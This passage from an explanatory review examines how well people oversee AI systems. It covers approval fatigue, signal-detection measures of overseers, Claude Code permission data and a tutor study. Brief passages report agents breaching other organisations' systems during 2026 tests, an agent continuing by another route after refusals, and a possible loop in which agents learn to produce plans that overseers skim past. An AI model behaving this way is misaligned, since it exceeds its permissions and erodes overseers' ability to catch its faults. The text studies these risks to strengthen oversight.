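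Cummings's objection is strongest against people who require a human decision shortly before every attack. It is weaker against Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who accept that people can exercise control well in advance. Certification could provide evidence that a system tracks the right reasons. The tracing condition would then require someone to understand the certificate's limits and take responsibility for using the system within them. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) treats certification as part of meaningful human control. Zamani makes a similar legal argument, that the concept works better as a framework for reviewing weapons and setting rules than as a standard for battlefield decisions.

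### An emergency that lasts seconds

Xu and colleagues in the Zhejiang group propose a model in which the person leads the human-AI team and has final control in an emergency. They cite Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory of meaningful human control, but describe such control as giving the operator enough situation awareness to make conscious, ethical decisions. The original theory is broader, because the person who understands the system and takes responsibility for it can also be a designer or regulator.

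If "final control" means that a person must make the decision during the emergency, the rule often can't work. Cummings puts the delay between seeing a problem and acting on it at about half a second, even for someone paying perfect attention. A car at 70 km/h travels almost 10 metres in that time, and farther if the driver must first understand an unexpected situation.

A weaker version gives the person the right to override the machine. Collision-avoidance systems on airliners work in roughly this way. In a split-second emergency, pilots follow the system by default but can overrule it, for example when the other aircraft's pilot has obviously overruled theirs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a pilot's responsibility therefore begins before the flight, with checking that the equipment will allow the pilot to act properly. If the pilot did these checks and the system still left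 no way to avoid a collision, responsibility may lie with its designers or with those who inspected and maintained it.

People can also make the decision in advance. Engineers, regulators and a car's owner might agree that the car should brake and pull over if its driver loses consciousness. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes something similar for weapons, with commanders setting directives before deployment. Xu and colleagues' example of a car out of control best fits this kind of advance decision. People chose the car's emergency routine, but the machine selects the action until a remote operator takes over. Calling a person the final decision-maker hides the machine's role and could lead investigators to blame a remote operator who connected after the car had swerved.

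### Feeling in control

Drivers and operators may not be able to tell how much control they have. In the Zhejiang group's thesis, the sense of control involves more than the power to change what happens. Gao and colleagues summarize it as having four components, one of which is strategies that compensate when actual control is missing.

People can feel more in control without gaining any power over a system. For example, a driver who can't influence an automated car might feel more in control after deciding that it drives much as she would. That feeling may still matter for her comfort and her willingness to use the car, but it is poor evidence that she could prevent a crash.

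The same problem affects any organisation that asks its overseers whether they feel in control. A caseworker who clicks "approve" 120 times a day may sincerely say yes. To test whether such answers are accurate, researchers could give some caseworkers a "reject" button that settles the claim and others one that only sends it to a manager who nearly always restores the AI's decision. If both groups felt equally in control, the survey would have missed the pseudo-option, and only the outcomes of the claims would reveal it.

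## Can human-centred design keep people in control?

An employer can fix a "reject" button that does nothing, but the caseworker may still not notice which refusals are wrong. Optimists think designers can solve that problem too and keep people in control of highly automated systems. Sceptics think that oversight often requires people to do something they are bad at, and that a better screen won't change this.

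### Automation and control as separate dimensions

On the traditional scale of automation levels, more automation always means less human control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) replaced this scale with two, one for how much the computer does and one for how much control the person has. He argued that designers should usually aim for high levels of both.

He illustrates the idea with four designs for a machine that gives pain relief to hospital patients:

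| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, and a lock prevents doses too close together | The patient squeezes a trigger, and software chooses a safe dose for that patient and illness |
| **Low human control** | A drip delivers a fixed amount | Software sets the dose from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors |

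The sensors can't measure how much pain the patient feels, so the trigger gives the software information it would otherwise lack. In the design that is high on both dimensions, hospital staff also monitor hundreds of these devices from a control centre.

Shneiderman finds the same combination in everyday products. A phone camera sets the focus and exposure but shows the picture before the user takes it. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can tap the person. Lift passengers choose a floor and watch their progress while software coordinates several lifts.

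He makes exceptions for airbags, which must inflate before anyone could approve the action, and for activities such as playing the piano, which people want to do themselves. He also warns of dangers at both extremes, which *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* calls over-automation and over-control. His example of over-automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software relied on a single sensor. The designers believed the software could not fail, so they left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. He recommends guarding against over-control with devices such as a lock that stops a drunk driver from starting a car.

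Most of these examples show people directing a machine, which is easier than catching its mistakes. Lift passengers don't inspect the cables, because backup safety systems protect them. A photographer can see that a picture is out of focus and easily take another. But a caseworker reviewing a benefit refusal may see no sign of an error, and the claimant may lose a month's rent before anyone finds it.

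Shneiderman acknowledges part of this problem. His list of unsolved problems includes the loss of skill and the difficulty of staying vigilant when people seldom need to act. He also calls for objective measures of control and automation, which are needed to test whether a product is high on both. His defenders can reply that the framework gives designers a goal that some systems may not reach. That is a good reason to look for a design like the camera's before giving up control, but it doesn't show that such a design exists for benefit claims.

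### Overseers who can't do the job

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents, including the European Commission's draft AI Act. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that a person can overrule the machine, and the most demanding require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people can't reliably provide the protection that any of these policies promises.

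People follow bad advice from automated systems and overrule good advice. In a London trial of live facial recognition, police judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they really were. American judges often detained defendants whom a risk-scoring system recommended releasing. They also added bias through their own discretion, often treating Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

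Green's second argument is that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges deciding sentences to consult COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court relied on judges to use their discretion and required the scores to come with a list of warnings. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, partly because he would have received the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useful only if it can affect the sentence, which exposes the defendant to errors that judges are poor at correcting.

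He would make government agencies justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

The evidence is less one-sided than Green's conclusion. He cites a study of child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Sterz and colleagues describe the research as mixed and cite a study in which decisions became more accurate when people had to choose from a set of options the system proposed. Green's alternative also depends on human reviewers, although they would have more time than a judge in court and could examine thousands of results together. His argument is therefore strongest against rules that assume oversight is effective, and it does not rule out oversight that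 an agency has tested.

### Agents that wear down their supervisors

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go further in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that supervising today's AI agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them. Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Passi works at the research institute Data & Society.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a user who wants an agent to finish a task but must also supervise it. The agent keeps asking for permission, and the user gradually stops reading the requests. Because the agent does most of the work, the user also gets less practice and becomes less able to spot mistakes. If the developer then treats approvals as evidence of good work when training the next version, careless approvals may teach the agent to produce confident plans that are easy to skim, which would lead to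 more careless approvals. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and have not measured it.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest remedies for both developers and employers. An agent could ask users to record their own decision before it shows its recommendation, or group related actions so that users can judge them together. Employers could limit shift lengths, have staff regularly work without AI, stop rewarding the volume of output, and avoid appointing reviewers who benefit from approval. Tracking how quickly people approve requests might reveal fatigue, but the researchers warn that employers could misuse such data to judge staff.

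One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. Another objection is that better logs and explanations will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but point out that reading them requires the same attention that long sessions reduce.

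Much of their evidence comes from older automation, chatbots and developers' accounts of their own work, so it makes the danger plausible but doesn't show how fast supervisors of agents decline. They also report no trial of their remedies together. Their slogan, "Oversight degrades the overseer", overstates their case, since they think better design and working conditions could prevent much of the damage. That view is closer to Shneiderman's than to Green's.

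### Too fast and too many

Even an alert, well-trained overseer may be too slow. *Human-controllable AI* gives the example of trading algorithms that destabilise a market before any trader can react, which makes the traders' authority meaningless. Shneiderman notes that such algorithms have caused crashes that cost billions of dollars within minutes.

Slower systems can still produce more than people can read. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant. It had 2,493 interactions with students in three months, far too many for the tutors to review as they happened. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 AI agent systems in use, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Even at ten steps each, a company running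 500 such tasks a day could generate 5,000 steps daily.

Besides live oversight, Faas and colleagues describe reviewing records afterwards and setting limits beforehand. After a trading crash, good logs often let market managers repair the damage. Records can't undo a fatal dose of medicine, so irreversible actions need limits in advance, and those limits cover only what somebody foresaw. Limits can also fail. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (August 2026) and Anadolu Agency in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

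### Oversight as fault detection

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the overseer as someone trying to detect a signal among distractions. Signal detection theory distinguishes between sensitivity (how well people can tell faulty outputs from sound ones) and response bias (how readily they object).

Suppose an overseer checks 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are faulty:

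| | Overseer flags it | Overseer passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faulty** | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| **Sound** | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| **Total** | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

She catches 35 of the 50 faults, a hit rate of 70%, and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 sound outputs, a false-alarm rate of 10%. Her sensitivity, written d′, is:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 0.52 − (−1.28) = 1.8

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A d′ of zero would mean she flagged the same proportion of faulty and sound outputs. Unlike the scores for appropriate reliance, d′ can be calculated without knowing her answer before she saw the AI's, but somebody must know which outputs were faulty.

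Of her 130 flags, 35 (27%) are right. If a better AI system makes ten faults in 1,000 outputs and her skill stays the same, she will catch seven and wrongly flag 99 of the 990 sound outputs, so about 7% of her flags will be right. A manager who looked only at her flags might conclude that she had become worse at the job, although her hit rate and false-alarm rate hadn't changed.

She could respond by raising fewer objections. With d′ still at 1.8 and ten faults, her options include these:

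| How readily she objects | Faults caught, out of 10 | Sound outputs wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seldom | 4 | 20 | 17% |
| As before | 7 | 99 | 7% |
| Often | 9 | 297 | 3% |

Telling her to be more careful may only move her to a lower row of the table. To catch more faults without more false alarms, she needs a higher d′, which might come from better information, more time or training.

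### When faults are rare

People tend to move up the table as faults become rarer. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, trained radiologists and airport security officers also miss more targets when targets are rare.

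People who seldom find a target become quicker to answer that there is none. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they make fewer false alarms as well as fewer hits, which suggests a change in response bias. They also look at fewer of the objects in each image, so they never look at some of the targets they miss.

Someone watching an AI agent work live faces the problem studied in Mackworth's vigilance experiments, while someone reading its finished reports is more like a radiologist reading a medical image. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance researchers usually study signals that appear briefly and vanish, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A slower pace might therefore help the person watching live but would not necessarily help the person reading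 reports.

Researchers have found the effect hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. The only change that helped was adding short bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer, but it also produced more false alarms.

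Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an overseer who misses planted faults should get a break or more training. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people screen each image. Planted faults may therefore be more useful for measuring attention than for improving it.

A more accurate AI system can be safer even if its overseer becomes less vigilant. In the first example, the overseer missed 15 of the 50 faults. If the better system makes only ten and the overseer misses six, fewer faulty outputs reach the public. The danger is greatest when a company gives the system more consequential work on the assumption that the overseer still catches 70% of faults.

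### Explanations, first answers and friction

Explanations may not help people find an AI system's mistakes, although regulators often hope they will. Green cites experiments in which explanations did not help people use a system's predictions and sometimes increased their trust in wrong ones. In another study he cites, showing people how a model worked made them worse at detecting and correcting its errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* likewise found no evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

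Other information may be more useful. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI system had extracted. The researchers varied what people learned before the task in one experiment and the design of the displayed information in the other. Both changes significantly affected how well people detected errors. For example, showing an extracted invoice total beside the original invoice would let the overseer check the total, whereas explaining why the AI chose that figure might only make it more convincing.

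Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. Shi and colleagues' experiment suggests why this might help. After seeing Sonnet's suggestions, people did worse on the questions it got wrong. Answering first would at least leave a record of their independent judgement. But deciding every case first removes most of the labour saving that the AI was supposed to provide. It is also harder with an agent that takes hundreds of steps, although before reading the agent's plan, a programmer could write down which files a change ought to affect.

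Deliberate friction means making people stop and think, for instance by asking what evidence would change their mind. A 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, cited by Faas and colleagues, found that such interventions can reduce overreliance on AI. Mitchell and colleagues note that users may dislike systems that do this, so a company competing for customers has a reason to leave the friction out. Friction can also lose its effect, because people pay less attention to repeated warnings, according to earlier research cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). It probably works best on the few actions that nobody can reverse.

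### How people approve agents' requests

AI agents that write software provide the best recent data on oversight at work. Many ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that Anthropic's earlier figure was 93%.

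A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since a careful person would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. To distinguish careful from careless approval, researchers need to include requests that people should refuse.

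Anthropic studied 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing which behaviour was being measured. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, about 17% when it appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

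Adding the testers' decisions to the automated check would have made little difference. The check alone would have stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 it let through, which would have raised the total to 943.

Anthropic used these results to justify making the check the default in its own product, so independent researchers should repeat the experiment. The testers were not working on their own projects, where a mistake could destroy months of their work. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the check blocked harmless commands in this experiment. Nobody can calculate its d′ without that rate, because a check that blocked everything would also have caught every dangerous command.

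The automated check also did better in the company's data from real use. Among sessions that the company's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But an AI model graded the harm, and users of the two modes may have differed in experience or kind of work.

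Users were much more critical of whole plans, rejecting 39% of them. Plans arrive less often than permission requests and are easier to relate to the user's goal. Users who rejected a plan had evidently read it, though some may have objected because they preferred another approach, not because they saw a danger.

Developers can also reduce the number of approval requests. According to an Anthropic figure cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), automatically approving actions inside a sandbox, an isolated area where the agent can do little damage, cut requests by 84%. This protects the user only if somebody has set the sandbox's boundaries correctly.

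In selective review, people check only the outputs most likely to need checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To meet a 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's outputs and 29.6% of the other's. A company that compared only the systems' accuracy would miss this difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 outputs.

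Under selective review, people never see faults in the work that isn't selected. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but testers in its experiment missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, which gives little reason for confidence in that advice. People may do better when they see few requests and have their own systems to protect, but the experiment did not test those conditions.

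Experienced users of Claude Code approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They may have learned to ignore routine steps and watch for problems. But counting interruptions doesn't show whether users interrupt at the right moments or how many problems they miss.

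### Three months overseeing a learning assistant

Most tests of oversight last an hour or less, but Faas and colleagues followed their eight tutors at Saarland University in Germany throughout a three-month teaching period. The tutors taught statistics to computer science students and also read anonymised conversations between 159 students and the AI assistant. They had to comment on at least five conversations a week, saying what the assistant should have done differently. The researchers attended 12 weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

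The tutors found the amount of work manageable and had enough freedom in how they did it. They complained that it was repetitive, that they couldn't see whether their comments changed anything, and that it gave them little contact with students. One described the task as "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". A workload questionnaire alone could have missed these problems.

In week nine the researchers made six changes:

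| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing conversations | Tutors valued it and could focus on more interesting cases |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | It created a sense of community |
| Feedback on the tutors' comments | Tutors valued it but wanted it more often |
| An option to save conversations for later | Tutors had little need of it, though one used it to prepare discussions with colleagues |
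| Messages to students | Some tutors felt more effective, but students couldn't reply |
| One revision of the assistant, based on the tutors' comments | Tutors saw more purpose in the work but wanted continuing changes |

After the changes, seven of the eight tutors gave higher ratings for mastery, which covers how well they understood the task and their effect on it. But all but one rated their sense of connection the same or lower, perhaps because sharing conversations with colleagues had made them notice how little contact they had with students.

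The tutors' comments changed the assistant's behaviour only once, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before letting them influence it. The interface therefore had little effect to show the tutors. The check was a sensible precaution for the students, but it left the tutors with little power over the assistant. To fix this, the teaching staff would have to adopt a regular procedure for turning comments into changes.

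The study had no comparison group, and the tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, near the end of a busy term. It also measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's errors they found. Faas and colleagues argue that bad oversight work leads to bad oversight. The search experiments, in which motivation reduced the effect of rarity, offer some support, but the tutor study did not test this claim.

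### What an interface can't supply

Some of the failures that sceptics describe come from poor design. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Weak human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request did not make clear what the user was approving. Some cases involved both problems. A request to run a short set-up script, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Designers could make the request more informative by showing which files the command would change, although users would still have to read it.

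Refusals can be just as unclear. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then continued in a different way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still within the limit they had intended. A better design would let people forbid a purpose, such as reading customers' data, as well as a particular command.

No interface can make a person react in a millisecond, and when faults are rare, most of an overseer's flags will still be false alarms unless their sensitivity (d′) is very high. These problems need limits set in advance, automated checks or a decision not to use the system for that job.

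Some faults also can't be seen in any single case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that scores job interviews and may discriminate against applicants whose first language isn't English. A reviewer who sees one low score can't tell whether it is part of a pattern. To find out, someone has to compare scores across groups of applicants, which is a different job from approving scores one by one.

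The tutors also disagreed about how the assistant should behave. One noticed that he had criticised it for something in one conversation and for the opposite in another. Sharing conversations helped tutors find such differences, but the teaching staff still had to decide how much help the assistant should give students. Tutors who learned from the assistant could also have started to judge it by standards they had picked up from it, which would make their judgement less independent.

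Fairness raises the same difficulty. Langer and colleagues point out that detecting an unfair output requires first choosing a standard of fairness. An employer might want the interview system to recommend equal shares of native and non-native speakers, or to predict job performance equally well for both. Two reviewers using the same screen could follow different standards and flag different applicants. Nobody could calculate either reviewer's d′ until the employer decided which scores counted as faults.
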